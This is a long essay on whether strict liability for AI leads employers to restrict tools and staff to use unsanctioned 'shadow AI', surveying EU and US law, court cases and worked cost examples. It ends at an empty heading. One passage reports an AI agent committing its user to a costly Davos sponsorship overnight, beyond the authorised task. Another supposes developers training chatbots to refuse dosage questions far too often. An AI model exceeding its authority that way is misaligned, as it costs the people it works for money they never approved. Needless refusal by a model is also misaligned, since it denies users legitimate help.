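# Whether strict AI liability pushes staff toward unsanctioned, less overseen tools

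## The claim and its four steps

Unsanctioned AI use, which the press usually calls "shadow AI", is the use of an AI tool for work without the employer's approval. It spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gave anyone with a browser a capable tool for writing and analysis. *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow* (Zimick, 2026) reports that even among corporate tax, legal and compliance professionals, 36% admit to it. Employers worry that staff will paste confidential data into services the organisation has no contract with, and rely on output that nobody else checks. Meanwhile, lawmakers and courts are working out who should pay when AI causes harm. Some critics of heavy liability argue that if organisations must pay too readily for AI's mistakes, the cautious ones will withhold AI from their staff, who will use it anyway without supervision.

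An incident at a Pennsylvania bank resembles the end of that story. In May 2026 an employee of Community Bank, while preparing a presentation, uploaded a file of customer names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an AI application that the bank had not approved. The employee used a personal account on a personal device, according to Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the bank became aware of the problem on 5 May, its parent company judged it "material" (important enough to investors to require disclosure) on 7 May, and the public filing followed on 11 May. The harm was that customer data had gone to an unapproved application; the filing, whose text Boardroom Alpha carries, mentions no disruption to the bank's operations or to customers' access to their accounts.

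However, no lawyer had refused Community Bank's staff an AI tool. The bank already offered an approved one, and the employee bypassed it. The incident is decent evidence that using unsanctioned tools can do harm, but it isn't evidence that liability law causes staff to use them.

English hospitals offer a closer example. In 2025 the national chief clinical information officer of NHS England, which runs the health service there, wrote to NHS bodies about AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The letter ordered them to stop dealing with suppliers whose products fell short of national standards. It also warned that liability for such products would rest with the local hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician, as HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reported. The letter said non-compliant scribes were "still being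 widely used in clinical practice", as quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Liability, restriction and irregular use therefore all appear in one document, but the use came before the order, and some of it may have had a local manager's approval. The critics' claim depends on what clinicians did next, and neither article reports whether they stopped, switched to a compliant product or carried on with their own phones.

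### The chain

Written out, the claim has four steps:

1. The law raises the cost that an organisation expects to bear if it uses AI.
2. The organisation restricts or withholds AI more than the risk of harm warrants.
3. Staff turn to unsanctioned tools.
4. Oversight falls, and more harm results than if the organisation had allowed the tool.

Oversight here means the employer's ability to know which AI tools staff use and on what data, to check the output, and to correct errors. Each step can be true while the next is false, which is easiest to see with invented numbers.

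Suppose a hospital is considering an AI scribe that would save £300,000 of doctors' time a year but make errors that do patients £100,000 worth of harm. A law that makes the hospital pay for all of that harm raises its expected cost by £100,000, so step 1 holds. But the hospital would still come out well ahead by buying the scribe, so step 2 does not follow. It would refuse only if something else went wrong. Courts might award much more than the harm done, or insurers might be unable to price the risk and decline to cover it. Most of the benefit might go to patients, who do not pay the hospital for it. Or the lawyer who advises on the purchase might be blamed for a lawsuit but get no credit for the hours saved. Step 2 requires over-avoidance, which means giving up a use of AI to escape legal risk even though its benefits to everyone exceed its harms. If the scribe's errors did £400,000 of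 harm, refusing it would be the right decision and the law would have worked as intended.

If the hospital does refuse, its doctors may go back to typing instead of turning to an unsanctioned tool. The displacement share is the fraction of blocked sanctioned use that reappears as unsanctioned use. It should be low when a tool is useless without a connection to the employer's own systems, and high when a phone is enough. Scribes fall somewhere between. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treats integration with the patient record as essential, partly because copying and pasting notes by hand introduces errors, but doctors can still copy and paste notes from a scribe that isn't integrated.

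Step 4 then turns on arithmetic that advocates on either side seldom do. Say that the approved scribe would have covered 1,000 consultations a week and that the refusal pushes 200 of them onto personal phones, a displacement share of 20%. The other 800 now carry no AI risk at all. Total harm from AI rises only if each unsanctioned consultation does more than five times the harm of a sanctioned one. In general, a refusal raises the harm when

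*d* × *h*ᵤ > *h*ₛ

where *d* is the displacement share, *h*ᵤ the average harm from an unsanctioned use and *h*ₛ the average harm from a sanctioned one. At a displacement share of 80%, unsanctioned use need only be a quarter more harmful than sanctioned use. (This leaves out any harm that the scribe would have prevented, by catching things a tired doctor leaves out of the note. It also leaves out the lost working time, which is a real cost of the refusal but a different complaint.)

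So a critic could be right that liability frightens hospitals and that some doctors then use their own phones, but wrong that patients end up worse protected.

### Three ways to be liable

"Liability" covers several rules that give employers quite different incentives. Suppose the hospital bought the scribe, and the software leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note. Another clinician relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

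Under negligence, a person or organisation must pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show, for instance, that the hospital started using the scribe without testing it, or that the doctor signed the note without reading it. If the hospital tested the scribe and trained its staff, and the doctor checked the note as carefully as a reasonable doctor would, the claim fails and the patient bears the loss.

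Strict liability removes that defence, so whoever is liable pays for the harm even after taking proper care. If the rule applies to the hospital, the patient needs to prove that the scribe's omission caused the reaction, and the quality of the hospital's testing no longer affects whether it is liable. Testing still helps, because fewer errors mean fewer claims, but the hospital can eliminate the cost of claims only by giving up the scribe. This is why critics of strict liability expect it to produce avoidance. A legislature could also make the developer, the firm that built the scribe, strictly liable and leave the hospital, as deployer, under ordinary negligence. The legal cost would then reach the hospital indirectly, through the price and the contract.

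Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not the employer was at fault. If the doctor negligently signed the note without reading it, the hospital pays even though it did everything properly. The employer's liability is strict, but it arises only when an employee has done something wrong.

Critics tend to understate how much vicarious liability complicates their argument. A hospital that refuses the scribe for fear of lawsuits may still face them, because a doctor who then uses a phone app and misses the allergy is still the hospital's employee. If it remains liable for that mistake, a well-advised hospital has a reason to consider, before refusing the scribe, whether staff will use unapproved tools instead. An employer's liability for the use of a tool it had forbidden depends on what a court counts as "the course of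 work", and courts have decided few cases about AI of any kind. NHS England describes liability for AI products in its own settings as "complex and largely uncharted" and advises buyers to involve their legal teams before procurement. That advice is sensible, but it adds a legal review before clinicians can use an approved tool, and they can download an app without any comparable review.

### Kinds of unsanctioned use

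Unsanctioned AI use, or shadow AI, is a recent branch of shadow IT, which is any software, device or service that staff use for work without the IT department's approval. Definitions of shadow AI differ over whose approval counts. IBM's *What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024) refers to the IT department, while the Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* refers to use outside an official policy or approved approach. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of doctors, counted a tool as shadow AI when it lacked both the hospital's endorsement and the safety assessment that European law requires for medical devices. The four-step claim is about what happens when employers withhold approval, so the employer's approval is the test that matters here. Even under that test, the term covers at least three situations.

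In the simplest case, the employer has banned the tool. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI altogether. Five of the eight said they used it secretly, and three participants described using it only on a personal laptop. Eight people is a tiny group, and they had an unusually strong motive, because the tools offset a disadvantage that sighted colleagues do not have. The interviews show that a ban can fail, but they give no usable estimate of how often.

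Often, though, nobody has ruled on the tool. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* reports that two-thirds of the hospitalists (doctors who treat inpatients) who answered a survey at one American institution used AI in clinical work. Most of these users had settled on OpenEvidence, a specialised medical product, and only four favoured ChatGPT. The institution had neither endorsed nor blocked any AI platform, so they lacked approval but were not defying a ban. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, are making such cases more common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that an agent can write scripts and set up automations that are themselves unsanctioned, though its user never thinks of them as new software.

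Employees may also use a personal account on an approved product, as when a firm pays for the business edition of a chatbot but an employee logs in to the consumer edition. The underlying model may be the same, but the contract differs, which changes the firm's access to the logs and its say over what the vendor does with the data. Community Bank's case may belong here or among the unapproved products, since the public reports do not name the application.

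Some of these situations fit the claim better than others. A banned tool fits it directly if fear of liability explains the ban. When nobody has decided whether to allow a tool, the reason might be lawyers' caution, but it might equally be an IT backlog. An employer who has bought the product can hardly have driven staff to it by refusing it, although providing a business edition with many of its features switched off could have a similar effect.

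### Three positions, and what would test them

Some people think strict liability backfires because it sets off all four steps and leaves the public less safe than a milder rule would. Others think it improves supervision, because an employer who pays for AI's mistakes has a reason to supply a good tool, train staff on it and monitor how they use it. A third view is that staff use unsanctioned tools for other reasons, such as speed, habit and poor official tools, so changing the liability rule would barely affect that use.

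Much of the material used to support the backfire view is about bans, not liability. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* argues that organisations which prohibit generative AI may create a more dangerous security position than the one they feared. DNV sells cybersecurity services, but the UK's data protection regulator gave a similar warning in a comment to the BBC's *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use*, saying that outlawing AI drives staff to use it "under the radar". Both statements concern steps 3 and 4, and both could be true even if fear of lawsuits has little to do with why firms ban chatbots. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) lists bans on favourite tools as one cause of secret use, alongside unclear guidelines, the wish for an edge over colleagues and the fear of looking replaceable.

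No published study appears to follow the whole chain from a change in liability law to unsanctioned use. Each piece of evidence bears on a particular link.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence tends to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Higher expected legal cost | Statutes, court rulings, insurance prices and exclusions | Whether managers see the cost as it is or imagine a larger one |
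| 2. Too much restriction | Research on defensive medicine (treatment choices that doctors make to avoid lawsuits and not for the patient's benefit); surveys of why firms hold AI back | Whether the uses that firms gave up were worth having |
| 3. Staff turn to unsanctioned tools | Studies of shadow IT; chatbot use before and after a ban; workplace surveys | Whether the same staff would have used the tools without a ban |
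| 4. Less oversight, more harm | Breach reports; comparisons of error and leakage rates | How much harm the approved tool would have done |

The usual difficulty at step 2 is establishing motive. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and three other large banks barred staff from using ChatGPT within months of its release, and banks had mostly lifted such bans by about 2025, according to American Banker. JPMorgan's restriction was in line with its ordinary policy on third-party software, according to CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT*. The bans and their reversal look like over-avoidance followed by a correction, but a bank that waits for a version it can control before letting staff use it with customer data may have weighed the risk about right.

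Evidence for step 3 is easy to misread because restrictions often follow unsanctioned use. The law firm Hill Dickinson told staff it was tightening access to AI tools after it had counted more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT in one week. (The firm denied to the Law Gazette that this was a ban, since staff could still ask for access.) An Ontario hospital blocked AI notetakers after one of them, running on a former doctor's personal account, joined a virtual meeting and recorded a discussion of seven patients (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool*, 2025). Samsung's 2023 ban also came after engineers had put source code into a public chatbot. A comparison of restrictive and permissive employers would therefore find plenty of unsanctioned use in the restrictive group's histories, even if every restriction had worked.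 To show displacement, a study has to measure what the same staff did before and after the rule changed, including on devices the employer cannot monitor.

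## What organisations are liable for when staff use AI

Very little of the AI law in force in December 2026 makes an organisation strictly liable for using AI at work. The main new strict liability rule, in the European Union, applies to software makers. Employers still face legal costs when their staff use AI, mostly from negligence law, liability for employees' mistakes, and data protection law.

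Arguments about "AI liability" often conflate three kinds of cost. The patient whose penicillin allergy was left out of a note by the hospital's AI scribe may sue the hospital for compensation. A regulator may fine the hospital, for instance because recordings of consultations went to a company that had no right to them. The hospital must also spend money on assessments, training and record-keeping whether or not anything goes wrong. Only the patient's lawsuit involves the kind of liability that the critics' claim is about. Replacing strict liability with negligence would not change the fines or the paperwork, so a hospital that had refused the scribe because of the paperwork would still refuse it.

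### Europe's strict rule falls on manufacturers

European Union member states must apply *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) from 9 December 2026. It replaces product liability rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and expressly lists software as a product. The explanatory recitals in the law's pre-publication text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treat AI providers as manufacturers and include software that customers use through the cloud.

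Even when liability does not depend on fault, the injured person has to prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that this defect caused the damage. Courts must presume one or both of these points if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. Member states may remove that defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

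A hospital that buys a scribe already on the market and uses it as intended is not a manufacturer, and the directive gives the patient no claim against it. An employer becomes a manufacturer only if it goes further than using the tool:

- it develops the software, even if only for its own use;
- it puts its own name or trademark on someone else's product and so presents itself as the maker;
- it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service.

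Branding matters most to firms that resell AI. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes. The threshold for modification is fairly high. Unless product safety rules set another test, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and also change or increase the hazard. Adjusting an AI scribe's note template would hardly qualify, but retraining a general chatbot to recommend drug doses might.

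The rule on own-use development deserves more attention because AI has made it easy for organisations to build small tools. If a hospital's IT department builds a scribe on top of a commercial model and uses it on patients, the hospital plausibly faces strict liability that it would have avoided by buying one. If this affects the hospital's behaviour, it should lead the hospital to buy tools instead of building them, which is very different from pushing doctors to use unsanctioned tools on their phones.

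The directive also covers a narrow range of harm. People, but not companies, can claim compensation for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination, which are most of what banks, law firms and recruiters worry about. If Community Bank had been European, the directive would not have covered the leak of its customers' details. Nor would it cover a chatbot's bad tax advice or a biased ranking of job applicants. Other laws may apply to all of these.

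Some physical harm could fall outside it too, because the recitals state that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. An AI scribe that omits a patient's allergy seems closer to malfunctioning software than to a bad newspaper column, but it is still unsettled when AI output counts as a defect rather than as information.

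The directive's timing also limits what it can explain. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. In late summer Reed Smith counted three member states that had written it into national law and twelve that had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its version in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), which covers apps, software and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). An injured person generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company until national law implements it, so some claimants will start under the old rules. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still defines a product as goods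 or electricity. Employers imposed many of their chatbot bans in 2023, before the EU had adopted the directive, so at most some of them were anticipating it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have made this easier, chiefly by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the proposal's return, while the centre-right replied that the existing AI Act was enough. They were mostly talking about AI companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law covering the testing and development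 of AI. The debate could still extend to deployers, since *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Socialist member Brando Benifei published the same month, also discussed the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

### The AI Act's duties on deployers

The AI Act sets duties and lets regulators fine those who break them, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell their workers before using such a system on them. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

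None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 26 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS), which include employment, education and credit assessment (the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For high-risk AI built into other products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency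 requirements*, 2026). Those rules include a duty to disclose deepfakes, which gives a hospital no reason to refuse an AI scribe.

When Article 26 does apply, it could support the critics' argument better than the product liability directive does, because it raises the cost of sanctioned use. An employer that approves a high-risk tool has to pay for oversight and logs. It is less clear whether an employer has the same duties if it bans the tool and an employee uses a chatbot to rank job applicants anyway. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority", and an employer could argue that this excludes forbidden use. If courts agreed, a ban would spare the employer both the duties and their cost. That incentive to ban tools would come from a compliance rule, so reforming strict liability would not remove it.

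### American law starts from negligence

No US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). People harmed by an organisation's AI must usually rely on negligence or vicarious liability instead. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) defends this arrangement, arguing that general tort law is ready for AI and that technology-specific statutes tend to entrench large incumbents.

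Courts can also apply the older strict liability for defective products to AI software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenage user's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction resembles the European one between software and information. The companies in the case had allegedly built the app or supplied its technology, and none was sued as an employer.

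Some states have changed the default rules in ways that affect deployers. California's AB 316 prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). A hospital can still argue that it took reasonable care. In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated tools materially influenced. The law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault (Nguyen et al.), so a deployer may reduce its share by using the tool carefully.

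The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create product liability claims against AI developers. It would reach deployers mainly when they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. It has not become law. Other federal politicians want to override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding AI statutes would do little to reduce a cautious employer's liability risk unless it also displaced ordinary negligence law, which creates most of that risk.

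Under negligence law, an organisation that did little wrong can still owe large damages, depending on how a state divides them. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 98% and a much richer defendant 1%. Under "joint and several liability", the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the richer defendant. Some states apply this rule only to defendants above a threshold share of fault. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold.

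The same researchers tested how people assign fault when an AI is involved and such a "liability cliff" is near. They recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four invented accidents, one of which involved an AI system deleting a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI, the person using it, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, part of its share moved to the user or the victim, even though the supplier could have absorbed it all. Scaling the remaining shares up to 100% explains some of this shift. After allowing for that, 26 of 95 judgments still showed a shift.

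This is unwelcome for employers. The study uses "deployer" to mean the supplier, but a hospital whose doctor operates a scribe is on the user's side, and any extra blame a jury puts on the doctor passes to the hospital through vicarious liability. The findings on the cliffs are more reassuring. Participants who learned about a threshold moved the fault across it in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that heard of no threshold, though a pooled analysis did find a small shift in victims' favour. Participants worked alone from short descriptions, so the percentages are weak evidence of what real juries would award. Still, an employer worried about paying far more than its share has more reason to worry about the apportionment rule than about jurors.

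### Whether a ban protects the employer

If a doctor misses the allergy while using a banned phone app, the hospital's vicarious liability depends on whether the doctor was acting in the course of employment. English courts have long distinguished between doing one's job in a forbidden way and doing something outside the job. Two cases about the same Victorian bus company show the difference.

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across a rival's bus and overturned it, although his written instructions forbade drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because he was doing the job it employed him to do, though badly. In *Beard v London General Omnibus Company* (1900), a conductor drove the bus in the driver's absence and injured someone. The company was not liable because driving was not part of a conductor's job. Courts still applied the principle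 in *Rose v Plenty* (1976), where a dairy had to compensate a boy hurt on a milk float even though it had forbidden its milkmen to let children help.

A doctor who writes notes with a banned app looks much more like the bus driver than the conductor, because writing notes is part of the job and the app is a forbidden way of doing it. A receptionist who used a chatbot to advise patients on drug doses would be more like the conductor. American courts similarly hold that disobedience alone does not take an act outside the scope of employment, though a "frolic" of the employee's own does. These are old cases about physical accidents, and a court could decide that uploading records to an outside company is different in kind, but I would not advise a hospital to count on that.

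The most reassuring case for employers concerns a data leak at the supermarket chain Morrisons, where an internal auditor posted the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the company's business. An employee who pastes a customer file into a chatbot to finish a presentation is trying to do the employer's work, so the decision probably protects few employers from liability for ordinary unsanctioned AI use.

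A ban has some legal value. If the patient claims that the hospital itself was careless, the ban is evidence that it took precautions, though weak evidence if managers knew that everyone ignored it. The ban can also hurt the hospital, because a court may consider a doctor more careless for breaking a safety rule, and the hospital is liable for the doctor's carelessness.

The scribe example shows how much the liability rule matters. The approved scribe did £100,000 of harm a year. If a fifth of this harm involved someone's carelessness, the hospital would pay £20,000 under negligence and vicarious liability. If the hospital refuses the scribe, a fifth of the consultations move to personal phones, and each is three times as harmful as before. Total harm falls to £60,000, but half of it now involves carelessness, because nobody has trained the doctors or checked the app. The hospital therefore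 pays £30,000, which is £10,000 more than if it had approved the scribe.

Strict liability for the tools the hospital supplies would reverse the incentive, since refusing to supply them would cut its bill from £100,000 to £30,000. If the strict rule also covered any other AI staff used for work, the bill after a refusal would be £60,000, and the hospital would have a good reason to find out which AI tools staff had on their phones. These figures are invented, but they suggest that critics should worry most about a strict rule that covers only approved tools.

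Banning a tool gives organisations less protection under data protection law. The law firm CMS writes in *Shadow AI* (2026) that organisations remain responsible under UK and EU law for how they process personal data, even when an employee has used an unauthorised tool. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice support that view. In a 2024 case, the legal database company juris argued that it did not have to compensate a customer for unwanted marketing because an employee had ignored its instructions. The court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by blaming someone who acts under its authority, although the customer still had to prove actual damage. In a 2023 case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the court held that regulators may fine a company for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its managers knew nothing about them.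 The breach must be intentional or negligent, however, so good precautions can still help a company avoid a fine.

AI agents complicate liability because the software, like the employee, can depart from its instructions. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. For an agent that changes its own goals without checking with anyone, Yao draws on the rule about employees' frolics and on strict product liability. If courts relied on logs, employers would have a strong reason to keep them, but they cannot do so for an agent running on an employee's personal account.

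### Which rules could make an employer hold back

| Rule | Who mainly pays | Is fault necessary? | Would refusing AI spare the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Developers, and employers that build, rebrand or substantially modify a tool | No, but the product must be defective | Yes, but buying a finished tool usually would too |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Yes | Partly; careful use also helps |
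| Vicarious liability | Employers | The employee's, not the employer's | Only if staff comply |
| EU data protection | Organisations that control the data | Yes, though in compensation claims the organisation must disprove it | Only if staff comply |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses | Developers and deployers | These are duties, with fines for breach | Probably, from December 2027 |

The critics' claim would best fit a rule that made employers pay for all harm from AI they merely use, however careful they were. None of the European or American laws described here contains such a rule. Data protection law and the AI Act's coming duties are the most likely to make a deployer restrict AI, and neither imposes strict liability.

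Strict liability on developers could still affect employers through prices and contracts. The EU directive bars a developer from using a contract to limit its liability towards the injured person. But it does not stop the developer from withdrawing a risky feature, or generally forbid a contract that makes the hospital reimburse the developer.

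## The case that strict liability backfires

None of the writers discussed here makes the whole backfire argument. Economists and lawyers who worry about liability explain why organisations might hold back AI (steps 1 and 2), but not what staff do afterwards. Security practitioners describe how staff get round a ban, whatever the reason for it (steps 3 and 4). The strongest version of the argument has to combine both accounts.

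Among legal writing, *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, comes closest to the ordinary employer's situation. Lyons argues that litigation risk makes companies hesitate to deploy AI even where it would make decisions fairer or more efficient, and that small firms and non-profits suffer most because they can't afford the audits, lawyers and insurance. However, the article's main example is Colorado's original AI Act, which did not impose strict liability. Firms that complied with the Act were presumed to have taken reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan criticizes strict liability itself, but only as applied to firms that develop large AI models, not to employers that use them.

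On security, DNV argues that when a company refuses staff a tool, the activity continues and the company can no longer monitor it. Goyal (2026) makes the same argument in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*.

### The employer's decision

Suppose a use of AI brings an employer a benefit *B* and causes expected harm *H*, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability (a 1% chance of a £1 million injury counts as £10,000). An employer that must pay exactly *H* gains *B* − *H*, so it uses AI whenever *B* is greater than *H*. If *B* includes everyone's benefits, that is also the best decision for society, so strict liability alone does not make employers avoid AI too much. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* makes this point with a steam railway whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. A duty to pay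 for the crops would let the trains run if they were worth the occasional fire, whereas a ban would stop them regardless.

The critics therefore need to explain why weighing costs and benefits would lead the employer to the wrong decision. One possible reason is that the employer may have to pay more than the harm amounts to, and legal costs can cause this even for a defendant that never loses. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a review of research on liability and innovation, gives the example of DuPont, a chemical company that supplied raw material to the jaw implant maker Vitek. After a flood of lawsuits bankrupted Vitek in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.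 Over the next five years, new implant patents fell substantially compared with patents for other medical devices, and in 1998 Congress exempted such suppliers from most liability.

DuPont's case was extreme, but litigation is generally expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) puts the administrative costs of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives a similar figure for product accidents. Defendants pay only part of these costs, which also include claimants' legal fees and the cost of running the courts.

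An employer who takes legal fees into account isn't necessarily being too cautious. If an accident will lead to a lawsuit, the lawyers' time is a real cost of the accident, and Shavell argues that injurers should ideally bear all of it, including the other side's share. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that the lawsuits may achieve nothing. If a hospital would be just as careful without them, the fees could deprive patients and doctors of a useful tool without preventing any harm.

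Awards can also exceed the harm. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that American courts make excessive and unpredictable awards, which hit new products with uncertain risks especially hard. Unpredictability matters less if awards average out to the harm done, because an employer can then buy insurance for roughly *H*. Insurance becomes expensive when insurers have too few past accidents to set a price, which Galasso and Luo think likely in the early stages of AI. Employers can also pay too little. A patient may never learn that an omission by an AI scribe caused a bad reaction, and if only half of injured people receive compensation, awards would have to be twice the harm for the hospital to pay *H* on average. A few enormous awards therefore don't show that employers pay too much overall.

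Ramakrishnan gives most weight to a different problem, that strict liability makes those who carry out an activity bear all of its costs even when most of its benefits go to other people. If developers had to pay whenever someone used a chatbot's dosage information for self-harm, they might train it to refuse dosage questions far too often. Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, also makes the choice between strict liability and negligence depend partly on how much an activity benefits outsiders. Employers face a version of this problem. Patients don't pay an NHS hospital extra when their doctor looks at them instead of a keyboard. A private clinic could recover some of the benefit through higher fees, so over-avoidance of AI would probably be greater in public services and charities.

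Defenders of strict liability such as Shavell (2018), who wants courts to apply it to common activities as well as unusual ones, reply that governments should subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's reasons for disabling one particular risky feature. The same goes for employers. A technology grant gives a hospital no reason to buy the scribe if the hospital receives the grant either way.

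### A worked example

In the earlier example, a hospital's AI scribe would bring £300,000 of benefits a year and do £100,000 of harm. Suppose that only £140,000 of the benefit reaches the hospital's budget, through lower spending on temporary staff, and the other £160,000 goes to doctors who finish earlier and patients who wait less. Suppose also that legal fees and generous awards add 50% to the cost of any harm the hospital has to pay for.

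| Situation | Benefit to the hospital | Hospital's bill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; hospital keeps all the benefit and pays exactly the harm | £300,000 | £100,000 | Uses the scribe |
| Strict liability; bill exceeds the harm | £300,000 | £150,000 | Uses the scribe |
| Strict liability; others get much of the benefit | £140,000 | £100,000 | Uses the scribe |
| Strict liability; both problems | £140,000 | £150,000 | Refuses |
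| Negligence; both problems, but a fifth of the harm involves carelessness | £140,000 | £30,000 | Uses the scribe |

Neither problem alone changes the decision, but together they lead the hospital to save itself £10,000 by refusing a scribe whose benefits exceed its harm by £200,000. The example also shows why we should expect over-avoidance only in some cases. If the scribe saved the hospital £250,000, the same inflated bill would not change its decision. Similarly, in Galasso and Luo's model of innovation, extra liability risk matters most for technologies that are only modestly more profitable than the existing one, and rarely stops a firm from developing a very profitable one.

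The hospital's decision may fall to a compliance officer, whose career may suffer from an accident but gains nothing from the time a tool saves. Say there is a 5% chance each year of a serious accident that would cost the officer a promotion worth £40,000. Approving the tool then costs the officer £2,000 a year on average and brings no personal gain, so the officer refuses, even when approval would have benefited the hospital overall. DNV similarly observes that saying no to AI often feels like the safest choice for chief information security officers.

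The effect of strict liability on this is less clear. It could make officers more timid, because the hospital pays after an accident however good its procedures were, but it could also reduce their influence. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good practice offers some protection from liability. Strict liability removes that argument, which leaves more decisions to businesspeople and programmers. Ramakrishnan considers this dangerous because those groups may be less sensitive to risk, but in a hospital it would mean fewer refusals. Officers also fear blame under negligence, so that fear isn't an argument against strict liability in particular.

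### When the rule treats AI more harshly than people

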